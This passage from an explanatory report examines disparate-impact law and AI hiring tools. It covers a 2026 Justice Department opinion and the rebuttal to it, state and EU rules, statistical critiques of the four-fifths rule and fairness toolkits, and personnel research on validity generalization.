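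The Office argues that employers who fear being sued over unequal results will start making decisions by race, and that the government may not push them to do so. Its main example is New Haven's conduct in Ricci. It also relies on a 2015 housing case in which the Supreme Court warned of "serious constitutional questions" if a statistical disparity were enough for liability. To avoid those questions, the Office reads Title VII as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination. An employer would be liable for a neutral practice only if the circumstances suggested a significant likelihood that the employer meant to discriminate.

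The employer then need only show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and being "convenient" or "helpful" is enough. Aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are presumed to be job-related. The applicant must still prove what caused the disparity, and any alternative that produces a smaller disparity must now be equally effective, taking its cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

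The Office concludes that the Guidelines' validation rules are unlawful because they demand more than this. It counts 34 items that the Guidelines call "essential" in the written record of a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. These include averages and standard deviations for the test scores and a full description of the measures of job performance. The Office thinks a typical employer cannot make sense of these requirements. It adds that exempting procedures without adverse impact helps little, because an employer often has to carry out a study to learn whether a procedure has any.

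The count is good evidence that the rules are burdensome, especially for a small employer, but weaker evidence that they are unnecessary. For instance, a full description of the performance measure would have addressed one of the defects the Supreme Court found in the *Albemarle* study.

Under the opinion, the hospital could probably keep the penalty for career gaps by saying that nurses who have been away from the ward may be out of practice. It would not need data on medication errors. The opinion does not cover age claims. The Office reasons that the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect category like race, so disparate-impact liability for age does not raise the same problem. The opinion therefore does not cover the group that Lin approved in Mobley, but it does cover the plaintiffs' race and sex claims.

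### The former officials' reply

On 1 July a group of former federal equal-employment officials, including former EEOC chairs Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises the rebuttal's five arguments.

The former officials begin with the text of Title VII, which since 1964 has barred practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. Those words concern effects, although the Office calls the Act's prohibitions "motive-based" and can point to its ban on discrimination "because of" race. The 1991 amendment favours the officials more clearly, because Congress gave employers the burden of proof, and presuming that tests are job-related would relieve them of much of it. The Office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes the two kinds that the Supreme Court rejected in Griggs.

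The officials also argue that the Supreme Court has long enforced the bans on intentional discrimination and unjustified impact without finding that they conflict. They criticise the Office for relying on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in Ricci, which no other justice joined, while ignoring how the majority reconciled the two bans. This is a good point about the statute, but it does not settle the constitutional issue, which the majority expressly left open.

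On the Constitution, the officials object that the Office identified no evidence that employers respond to the law by making decisions based on race. New Haven is arguably one example, but a single city is weak evidence, and the firefighters won their case against it under existing Title VII. The officials also dispute the Office's use of *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights decision. That case was about the intentional use of race in drawing congressional districts, which is very different from using a neutral hiring test.

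The officials' fourth objection is to the standard of proof. They argue that if employers lose only when a practice has "no plausible job-relatedness", they can adopt all sorts of criteria without checking that those criteria suit the job. Their fifth objection is that the opinion would, they believe, give employers wide latitude to use AI tools that nobody has properly validated. They call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems.

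This last argument is persuasive. Almost any résumé-based score has some plausible connection with work, so applicants could hardly ever challenge one successfully under the Office's standard. The Office's list of examples does not include AI scores, and psychologists have studied aptitude tests for decades, while a vendor's scoring instruction may be only a month old. The officials advise employers to keep checking that their criteria are job-related, because a change in federal enforcement does not change the statute.

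### Withdrawing the Guidelines

The EEOC had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims even before the opinion, according to the National Law Review, and on 4 June 2026 it adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination. Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines is more complicated because four agencies issued them together. The Office of Personnel Management, which succeeded one of the four, the Civil Service Commission, issued an interim rule in July. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent its own proposed rescission to the White House for review in October, but it had not yet rescinded the Guidelines at that stage.

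The agency has withdrawn other documents that are easy to confuse with the rules on validation, but these votes did not remove the rules themselves. On 30 June it rescinded two documents on voluntary affirmative action. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

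Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the Justice Department's opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green says it binds only the EEOC, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds every federal agency. Neither treats it as a court ruling. Only Congress can amend Title VII, and the courts interpret it, as seven civil-rights organisations stress in a joint statement reprinted in Ms. Magazine (2026).

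Applicants can therefore still sue, as Mobley did, and judges can apply the cases from Griggs onwards. If the Guidelines are withdrawn, employers will lose a detailed account of what a good study contains, but they will still have to show that a challenged practice is job-related. They may also argue in court that the Office's easier standard is correct, and Crowell & Moring expects such challenges. Until the Supreme Court rules, an employer that gives up validation risks being held to the stricter standard.

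### State and European rules

An employer may also have to satisfy state law, which the federal opinion does not change. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that lawyers and labour economists advise employers to keep monitoring their results, partly for this reason.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, or from using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for employment decisions. New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules in December 2025 that set out disparate-impact liability under state law and apply it to automated tools. Neither state requires employers to validate a tool before using it.

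California comes closer to rewarding early testing. Under its Civil Rights Council's regulations, in force since October 2025, a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The regulations also treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, much as Lin did. A hospital that wants credit for its vendor's tests would need to see the results and be willing to show them to a judge, which would be difficult if the vendor keeps them privileged.

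Colorado's 2024 law went further than the other three by requiring companies that build high-risk AI systems, as well as those that use them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators then postponed its start from February to June 2026 so they could reconsider its terms. The 2024 text may therefore not match Colorado's current law.

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for developing a general-purpose model and for using it. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to prepare technical documentation and tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. None of these developers has to show that its model would choose fairly among applicants for a job such as nursing.

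The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Among other things, the supplier must examine the data for possible bias, and the employer must assign people to oversee the software. These rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so employers can't rely on the original date.

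A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the supplier of a high-risk system under the Act. The vendor in the example would take on the supplier's duties when it turned the model into a résumé ranker. If the hospital had instead set up a general chatbot to rank its own applicants, it could take on those duties.

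## Statistical studies of the four-fifths rule

Before an employer has to justify a hiring procedure, an applicant must show that it selects groups at different rates. AI developers and auditors often measure this difference with the four-fifths rule. Scholars have criticised the rule since the agencies issued it in 1978, partly because the ratio of selection rates it uses depends heavily on how many people apply and how many the employer selects. A model's developer does not know either number before release.

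### The wording of the rule

The four-fifths rule compares the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of "the group with the highest rate". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, federal enforcement agencies will "generally" treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest as "evidence of adverse impact", and will generally not treat a rate above four-fifths that way. The same paragraph has exceptions in both directions.

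A difference in selection rates that passes the four-fifths rule may still be adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A difference that fails the rule may not be adverse impact if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has produced an unusual pool of applicants. Suppose a hospital advertises for nurses who have taken career breaks, and twice as many women apply as usual. The selection rate for women could fall even if the hospital hires more of them than before.

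When an employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider its results over a longer period, or results from elsewhere if others used the procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances". A hospital might therefore be able to use its vendor's figures from other hospitals. This option is less useful to the developer of a general-purpose model, whose customers use the model in very different ways.

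Both the ratio and any significance test require counts of applicants by group. If an employer has not kept these counts and employs few members of a group, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to propose ending the duty to keep these records, separately from its plan to rescind the rules on validation.

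### Small and large samples

Suppose an employer selects 10 of 20 men and 4 of 11 women:

impact ratio = (4 ÷ 11) ÷ (10 ÷ 20) = 0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.73

This ratio is below 0.8, but it would have been 0.91 if the employer had selected one more woman. If the procedure treated both groups alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 71% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a significance test suited to small samples. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out chance.

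Now suppose a much larger employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the gap of eight percentage points is more than 11 standard errors, where one standard error is roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. A gap of more than about two standard errors is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation here. If the employer had selected women at the men's rate, it would have selected 800 more of them.

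Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but the larger firm's gap is better evidence of a real difference. Even that gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so 200 applicants are too few to establish a gap of this size at the 5% level.

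Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, estimated how often the ratio misleads by simulating employers that hired in two stages from pools of 200, 400 or 2,000 applicants. In the first set of simulations, the minority and majority groups had the same distribution of scores, so any sign of adverse impact was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, false alarms occurred between 10% and 35% of the time when the selection rate was 10% or 30%. Such a pool contains only 24 minority applicants. At a selection rate of 10%, the employer would expect to choose two or three of them, so choosing one more or one fewer can move the ratio across 0.8.

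Roth and colleagues found far fewer false alarms when they followed each low ratio with a significance test. In a second set of simulations, they gave the two groups realistic differences in scores. About three-quarters of the simulated employers that used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview then had ratios below 0.8. These were not false alarms in the same sense, because the groups' scores did differ. However, a low ratio alone can't show whether a test underrates a group.

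Adding a significance test also has a drawback, because with few applicants it will miss many real differences. Suppose a procedure tends to select 30% of majority applicants and 15% of minority applicants. In the same pool of 176 majority and 24 minority applicants, the ratio will be below 0.8 about 87% of the time, but a standard significance test will detect the difference only about a third of the time. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that a small employer's procedure treats groups alike.

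### Standard deviations in court

Courts have mostly preferred significance tests to the four-fifths rule. In Watson, the Supreme Court said that the rule "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Raghavan and Kim conclude from this and later appeals that a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

The courts' usual benchmark comes from Castaneda v. Partida (1977), a case about grand juries in a Texas county. Mexican Americans made up 79% of the population but only 339 of the 870 people the county summoned over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Supreme Court remarked that, in a large sample, a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was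 random.

The Court applied the same arithmetic to hiring in Hazelwood School District v. United States (1977). A school district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. The federal government compared this with the teachers in the whole area, 15.4% of whom were Black. At that rate, the district would have hired about 62 Black teachers, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. The district wanted to exclude the city of St. Louis, which had been making special efforts to recruit Black teachers. Without the city, the area's figure was 5.7%, the expected number was about 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which comparison was right.

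Both cases were about intentional discrimination, but courts have since used the method for disparate impact as well. In Hazelwood, whether the same hiring record showed a statistically significant disparity depended on which labour market it was compared with. This is a problem for testing a model before release, because a developer that invents a pool of applicants is choosing the labour market for employers it doesn't know.

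The ratio is also a weak test when nearly everyone passes, because it compares selection rates rather than rejection rates. Suppose 98% of men and 90% of women pass a background check. The impact ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or 0.92, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 2% of men and 10% of women fail, so the check rejects women at five times the men's rate.

Jones v. City of Boston (2014) concerned the city's testing of police officers' hair for drugs. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers and 0.3% of white officers tested positive for cocaine. Black officers failed about four times as often, but the ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The First Circuit held that the statistically significant difference was enough to establish a disparate impact, and that courts "should not treat the rule as generally decisive". It did not require the officers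 to show separately that the difference was large enough to matter in practice. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether the city could justify the test.

### The same scores at different cutoffs

The ratio also changes with how selective the employer is, as it did for the warehouse's code-matching test. Suppose a model scores résumés, and men average 70 and women 65. Scores in each group are normally distributed (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 10, so the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

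| Cutoff | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | Women's rejection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 84% | 69% | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| 70 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 1.4 |
| 80 | 16% | 7% | 0.42 | 1.1 |

The ratio falls as the cutoff rises because a bell curve thins out quickly toward the top, and the women's curve does so at lower scores. With this gap between the groups, an employer can satisfy the four-fifths rule only if it passes at least about 81% of the men. The last column shows the opposite trend. The cutoff of 60 is the only one that satisfies the rule, but it also produces the largest relative difference between women's and men's chances of rejection.

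The four-fifths rule can flag an employer with a small gap in hiring rates and pass one with a much larger gap. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with another that hires 90% and 73%. The ratio is 0.75 at the first and 0.81 at the second, so only the first falls below four-fifths. But the gap is half a percentage point at the first employer and 17 points at the second. If Black applicants were hired at the same rate as white applicants, 5 more of every 1,000 would get a job at the first employer and 170 more at the second.

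A developer that doesn't know an employer's cutoff might test the model at a cutoff of 60 and report an impact ratio of 0.82. That figure would be correct but useless to a hospital that interviews only the highest scorers. If the developer chose a stricter cutoff to be safe, it might report adverse impact that most of its customers would never see.

A developer would do better to publish each group's full score distribution, or at least the gap between the groups' average scores in standard deviations, so that each employer can work out the ratio at its own cutoff. If women average only a fifth of a standard deviation below men, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's would be about 0.97 at a warehouse that passes 95% of men, but about 0.69 at a hospital that passes the top 10% of men. This assumes that scores follow bell curves and that each employer's applicants resemble the people in the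 developer's test. The second assumption is doubtful for the hospital, because its applicants have all qualified as nurses and may differ less from one another, or differ in other ways.

Some uses have no cutoff. An employer might interview people in order of score until it finds someone to hire, or a recruiter might treat the score as one consideration among many. Raghavan and Kim point out that a test based on an assumed threshold would not reflect either practice. They also worry that a vendor could choose a cutoff that makes selection rates look equal while the ranking still favours one group. With the scores in the table, a vendor could set the cutoff at 60 and report a ratio of 0.82. If recruiters then called only people who scored above 80, the ratio for calls would be 0.42.

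General-purpose models are harder to test because they often produce text rather than scores. If a recruiter asks a model to summarise each résumé, the model may describe men's experience more favourably than women's without selecting anyone. There is no selection rate until the recruiter acts on the summaries, and that rate also reflects the recruiter's own judgment. Raghavan and Kim consider statistical tests of selection rates poorly suited to such systems.

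### From enforcement guide to software metric

In computer science, the rule acquired a more exact form and a more ambitious name. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed that a set of data has "disparate impact" if

(share of the minority group that gets a "yes") ÷ (share of the majority group that gets a "yes") ≤ 0.8

They called this a generalization of the agencies' rule because it could apply to any yes/no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. They acknowledged that disparate impact is not in itself illegal and, in a footnote, that their definition ignores statistical significance.

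Feldman and colleagues wanted to certify in advance that no program making decisions from a dataset could have a ratio of 0.8 or less. They did this by testing how well one can guess a person's group from the rest of the data. Suppose a tool selects 60% of men and 48% of women, a ratio of exactly 0.8. Someone who guesses that everyone selected is a man and everyone rejected is a woman will be wrong about 48% of the women and 40% of the men. They call the average of these two rates the balanced error rate. Here it is 44%, slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. If the ratio were lower and the tool still selected 48% of women, the guesses would be more accurate. So if nobody can guess sex from the data with a balanced error rate of 44% or less, no tool that selects 48% of women can have a ratio of 0.8 or less.

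In general, where β is the share of the minority group that the tool selects, the threshold is

balanced error rate = 1/2 − β/8

This is appealing for testing before release because it covers decisions that nobody has yet specified. In experiments with three kinds of classifier, data that passed the test did not produce disparate impact. But the threshold depends on the selection rate, which a developer doesn't know. If an employer selects only 4% of women, the threshold rises to 49.5%, and the data must reveal almost nothing about sex. Feldman and colleagues recognised that the guarantee becomes meaningless as β approaches zero. They also proposed altering the data until the group was hard to guess, with some loss of accuracy. Ordinary résumés would seldom pass even at a lower threshold, since first names alone usually reveal an applicant's sex.

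Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that the metric is not really a generalization of the rule, and they reconstruct how one was turned into the other. The agencies wrote that a low ratio was generally evidence of adverse impact, but the metric defines adverse impact as a low ratio. It also covers any decision with a good and a bad outcome, although the agencies were writing about employment. Finally, it reduces race, sex and ethnicity to a two-way split, and compares the minority with the majority instead of with the group that has the highest rate.

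Changing the comparison group can reverse the result. Suppose an employer selects 50% of its white applicants, who are the majority, 70% of its Asian applicants and 42% of its Black applicants. The metric compares Black applicants with white applicants and gives a ratio of 0.84, which passes. The Uniform Guidelines compare Black applicants with Asian applicants, who have the highest selection rate, and the ratio is 0.60, which fails. Watkins and colleagues show that comparing every group with the highest rate and reporting the lowest ratio would fix this fault. They would still object to calling the result "disparate impact", because a legal finding also depends on the choice of comparison population and on whether the employer can justify the practice.

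They are right about the name, and it has had practical consequences, because programmers have built the metric into software for checking models. Watkins and colleagues examined seven such toolkits, some free and some proprietary, in February 2022. The four with public figures had more than 600,000 downloads between them:

| Toolkit | Downloads, February 2022 | Name for the ratio | Suggests 80%? |
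|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | 392,000 | Selection rate ratio | No |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | 179,000 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
| Aequitas | 84,000 | Impact parity | Yes |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 21,000 | 4/5 test | Yes |

The documentation for Audit-AI called 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", which it has never been. Aequitas also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, such as the false positive rate, though the agencies never proposed it for those. Fairlearn, which accounted for more than half of the downloads, suggested no threshold and did not use the legal name. But Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, couldn't find one, and took 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

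The same simplification appears in research papers. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) describes the rule as a requirement that a minority's selection rate be at least 80% of the majority's. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, report that researchers often allow a tolerance of 0.2 when they test for equal acceptance rates, to match the four-fifths rule. Chien and colleagues, who complain that machine-learning research overemphasises the rule, wrongly write that the Supreme Court endorsed it in Griggs, which was decided seven years before the Uniform Guidelines were issued.

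A more serious problem is that a program can satisfy the ratio without treating people well. Carey and Wu describe a "lazy" way to do this, which is to choose carefully among one group's applicants and at random among the other's. A hospital that did this could select both groups at the same rate while turning away the best nurses in the second group. A developer that checked only selection rates would not detect the difference in treatment.

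Raghavan and Kim describe how vendors use such tests. A vendor builds a model, compares selection rates, removes the data that contribute most to any significant gap, and rebuilds until the model passes. This can remove a real source of unfairness, such as a penalty for career gaps that has nothing to do with the work. But a vendor that stops once the model passes may never learn why the gap arose. Raghavan and Kim do not object to checking selection rates before an employer uses a test, which personnel psychologists have long done. Psychologists weigh the ratio against the evidence of validity before deciding whether to change the test, and software that enforces the ratio automatically omits that judgment.

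### In defence of a rough screen

Much of this criticism is of people who treat the four-fifths rule as a definition of fairness, when the agencies intended it as a guide to which employers deserved a closer look. The rule has advantages for that purpose. Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, grant that it is intuitive and simple to calculate, although they also list its ambiguities. A small employer needs only four numbers to apply it. False alarms are tolerable if they only lead to a closer look, and in the example with 24 minority applicants, the ratio was much better than a significance test at detecting a real difference. This defence is much weaker when a vendor treats 0.8 as a pass mark, because then nobody investigates further.

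The ratio is also useful in very large samples, where a significance test will detect differences too small to matter. If an employer selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors, far beyond the courts' usual benchmark, but the ratio is 0.98. Many people would think a gap of one percentage point too small to justify a lawsuit, although the Boston drug test shows that such a gap can look much more serious when failure is rare and people who fail lose their jobs.

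This matters especially for tests before release, because a developer can generate as many made-up résumés as it is willing to pay for. Whether a difference is statistically significant therefore depends partly on the developer's budget. Almost any difference will be significant in a test with a million résumés, and hardly any will be in a test with fifty. The size of the difference doesn't depend on the budget in this way, so it is more informative to a prospective employer, provided the developer also reports how precisely it measured the difference.

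A confidence interval combines the two kinds of information. For the employer that selected 10 of 20 men and 4 of 11 women, the 95% interval around the ratio of 0.73 runs from about 0.30 to 1.78, so the results are compatible with a procedure that strongly favours either sex. For the employer with 20,000 applicants, the interval around 0.84 runs from 0.81 to 0.87, so the procedure almost certainly favours men, though by less than the four-fifths rule allows. Whether that employer should accept the gap depends on how well its scores predict job performance, which selection rates don't measure.

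## Personnel research on relying on validity evidence from other jobs

Many employers have too few workers for a study of how well a test predicts job performance, so psychologists have spent decades working out when evidence from one workplace can justify using a test at another. The developer of a general-purpose model has a more extreme version of this problem, since it has no workers to study and doesn't know which jobs its customers will fill.

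### Borrowing a publisher's study

Suppose a publisher sells a test of dose calculations and has a study showing that nurses with high scores make fewer medication errors. A hospital with 15 nurses wants to use the test, but the test has an adverse impact and the hospital is too small to run its own study. Section 7 of the Uniform Guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the hospital rely on the publisher's study under certain conditions. Psychologists call this transported validity.

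The study must meet the same technical standards as an employer's own criterion-related study and clearly demonstrate that the test is valid. The hospital should find out before it buys the test whether the publisher will share the study's details, because the hospital, not the publisher, will have to defend the test.

The nurses in the study and the nurses at the hospital must also perform "substantially the same major work behaviors". Someone must have analysed both jobs to establish this, because a shared job title is not enough. If the publisher studied intensive-care nurses who calculate doses, and the hospital's nurses mostly hand out pre-packaged ones, the hospital probably can't use the study. A model's developer cannot make this comparison before release because it does not know what job the model will be used for.

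Finally, the study must have examined whether the test is fair to each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the hospital's labour market. If it did not, the agencies still let a hospital that cannot investigate fairness itself use the test until research elsewhere shows the test is unfair or the hospital can do its own study.

Even then, the hospital cannot rely on the study if another difference between the two settings is likely to affect validity significantly. It would then have to run its own study, change the procedure to eliminate the adverse impact, or find another legal justification. The agencies encourage employers to run cooperative studies, which might suit a group of small hospitals.

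Under Section 9 of the Guidelines, the agencies will not accept a test's reputation, its name, promotional literature, testimonials or the seller's credentials as evidence of validity. A vendor that labels its output a "clinical readiness score" has not shown that the score measures clinical readiness. The agencies also rule out data on how often employers use a procedure, which makes it hard to rely on Justice Stevens's suggestion in *Washington v. Davis* that wide use implies neutrality.

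A developer might cite its model's passing score on a nursing exam. The score is empirical evidence of how well the model answers nursing questions, but it does not establish that the model can tell which applicants will be good nurses.

### Why small studies disagree

Until the 1970s, most personnel psychologists thought every employer needed a local validation study. They had noticed that the same kind of test often predicted performance at one workplace but not at another, even when the jobs looked alike. They concluded that validity depended on features of each workplace that a job analysis could not identify. In *Validity generalization as a test validation approach*, McDaniel (2007) calls this view the situational specificity hypothesis.

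In 1977 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter suggested that studies of the same hiring test got different results largely by chance. Most of the studies were small, so their results would have varied even if the test worked equally well everywhere. Their method, validity generalization, pools many studies and estimates how much of the variation is due to chance. If chance explains most of it, an employer can argue that the test is valid for its own jobs too.

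Suppose many employers study the same kind of test with 68 workers each, and the average correlation with job performance is 0.25. If the true correlation were 0.25 at every workplace, chance alone would give the results a standard deviation of about

(1 − 0.25²) ÷ √(68 − 1) = 0.94 ÷ 8.19 = 0.11

With 68 workers, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Almost half of the employers would therefore get a nonsignificant result and might conclude that the test was useless, although it worked equally well for all of them.

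Suppose the correlations the employers report have a standard deviation of 0.12. Psychologists separate chance from real differences by comparing variances, the squares of the standard deviations. Chance accounts for about 0.0131 of the observed 0.0144, or 91%. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.04, so the true correlation would lie between about 0.20 and 0.30 at 80% of workplaces. A small employer would learn more from these pooled results than from its own study, because with 30 workers, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.17.

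The method can also show that validity does not generalize. If the reported correlations had a standard deviation of 0.20, chance would account for only a third of the variance. The true correlation would then range from about 0.04 to 0.46 across the middle 80% of workplaces, so the average of 0.25 would be a poor estimate for any one workplace.

### The dispute over how valid the tests are

Researchers who pool validity studies usually adjust the average correlation upwards, for two reasons. Supervisors' ratings are inconsistent, which weakens any correlation with them. The workers in a study have also already been hired, so their test scores may vary less than applicants' scores do. This narrowing, called range restriction, weakens the correlation too.

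The adjustments can be large. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.25 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, where 1 means perfectly consistent. Dividing 0.25 by the square root of 0.60 raises the correlation to 0.32. The standard correction for the narrower spread of workers' scores assumes that the employer hired on the test itself. It raises the correlation to 0.44 if workers' scores are 70% as spread out as applicants' scores, but only to 0.35 if they are 90% as spread out. The final figure depends heavily on how much applicants' scores vary, which researchers often don't know.

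Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction. Most estimates of range restriction came from predictive studies, in which an employer tests applicants and later measures the performance of those it hires. But about 80% of the research consists of concurrent studies, in which an employer tests people who already work there. Because it hired them on some other basis, their scores on the new test may vary nearly as much as applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they saw no sound basis for estimating range restriction.

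*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) sets out the practical consequences. The table compares some of the new estimates with an influential set that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. The last column gives the average gap between white and Black people's scores, in standard deviations.

| Procedure | 1998 validity | Revised validity | One setting in ten is below | White–Black gap |
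|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |

Procedures that employers build around a particular job tended to have higher validity than tests of general traits. For some procedures, validity also varied a good deal across settings. Structured interviews had the highest average, but their validity ranged from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so an employer that relies on the average could be badly wrong about its own interviews.

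The revision also helps applicants who argue for a less discriminatory alternative. Dropping the cognitive test from a combination of six procedures removes the one with the largest gap between white and Black applicants. On the older estimates, this lowers validity from 0.66 to 0.46, but on the revised ones it lowers validity only from 0.61 to 0.56.

Other psychologists object. Ones and Viswesvaran defend correcting concurrent studies for range restriction in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. Kulikowski argues in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that downgrading cognitive tests is premature and that the new estimates depend on too many subjective decisions. Sackett's group replied to another critique in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), saying that they favour correction when researchers have the necessary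 information, and that severe restriction is uncommon in concurrent studies. The debate continued in 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

The critics are right that making no correction also rests on an assumption and tends to understate validity. But applying a figure from one kind of study to another is hard to justify without evidence that the two are alike. It is much the same mistake as relying on a validity study from a different job.

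The age of the evidence may matter more than the corrections. According to Sackett and colleagues, the 1998 estimate for cognitive tests came entirely from studies now at least 50 years old. A newer analysis of 113 studies from this century gave a corrected estimate of 0.23. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, examined 649 correlations from four periods and found a steep decline. At the extremes, cognitive tests accounted for 42.3% of the variation in performance in the older data and 2.6% in the recent data, equivalent to correlations of about 0.65 and 0.16. Steel and Fariborzi attribute the decline to rising education. Employers now often require degrees, so applicants for a given job differ less in ability than they used to. If they are right, a test can become less useful even when its questions stay the same.

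### Generalization in court

Atlas Paper Box, a company in Chattanooga, Tennessee, screened office applicants with the Wonderlic, a test the Supreme Court had considered in *Griggs* and *Albemarle*. The company set a target score of 25, although the test's manual suggested 21 for typists, 19 for file clerks and 18 for telephone operators. Almost three-quarters of white applicants and well over 90% of Black applicants scored below 25. Over 15 years the company hired no Black office workers and 121 white ones, 29 of whom had scored below the target.

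In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Atlas Paper Box Company* (1989), the employer had only 25 to 30 clerical workers, and the trial judge thought that a study of so few people would be statistically meaningless. The company relied instead on validity generalization. Its expert was John Hunter himself, who had never visited the office or studied its jobs. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Tennessee, ruled that the theory was not appropriate "under these circumstances". It held that someone had to investigate the jobs on site and show that they were similar to those in the earlier research.

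Judge Cook, one of the three judges, went further in a separate opinion, calling Hunter's theory "totally unacceptable" as a matter of law. He recalled another case in which Hunter had testified that cognitive ability was highly correlated with being a good lemon picker. The other two judges did not adopt Cook's view and expressly left open whether the Wonderlic could be job-related for clerks.

The trial judge was right about the statistics, since a study of 30 workers could easily fail to show that a useful test works. That justifies looking for evidence elsewhere, but the employer still has to find out whether the evidence concerns similar work. Atlas could have had someone analyse its clerical jobs. The case is also a weak precedent against generalization itself, because the company had applied its own cutoff unevenly.

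Ford used pooled evidence more cautiously, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Williams v. Ford Motor Company* (1999). Its hourly production workers rotated among assignments, so Ford wanted one set of tests for all of them. Its consultants visited more than a dozen plants and had supervisors rate the importance of each job requirement. They later found a correlation of 0.30 between test scores and job performance among 105 workers. After that, they reviewed 61 studies of similar tests at other employers. The trial judge ruled for Ford based on its content and criterion-related studies, so the pooled evidence supplemented Ford's research on its own jobs.

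### Building evidence from parts of jobs

An employer can also compare parts of jobs rather than whole ones. In synthetic validity, researchers break jobs into components, such as keeping records or dealing with the public, and study which tests predict performance on each component across many jobs. To assess tests for a new job, they identify its components and combine the evidence for each.

Suppose a clinic is hiring its only receptionist, and the job is 60% record-keeping and 40% dealing with patients. In studies of other jobs, one test correlates 0.30 with accurate record-keeping and another correlates 0.25 with helping customers well. If the clinic weights the two tests 60:40, it can expect the combined score to correlate about 0.28 with overall performance. This assumes that the two tests are unrelated to each other, as are the two skills, and that each test predicts only its own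 skill. It also assumes that the job requires no other skill, although keeping accurate records while an anxious patient is talking may be one.

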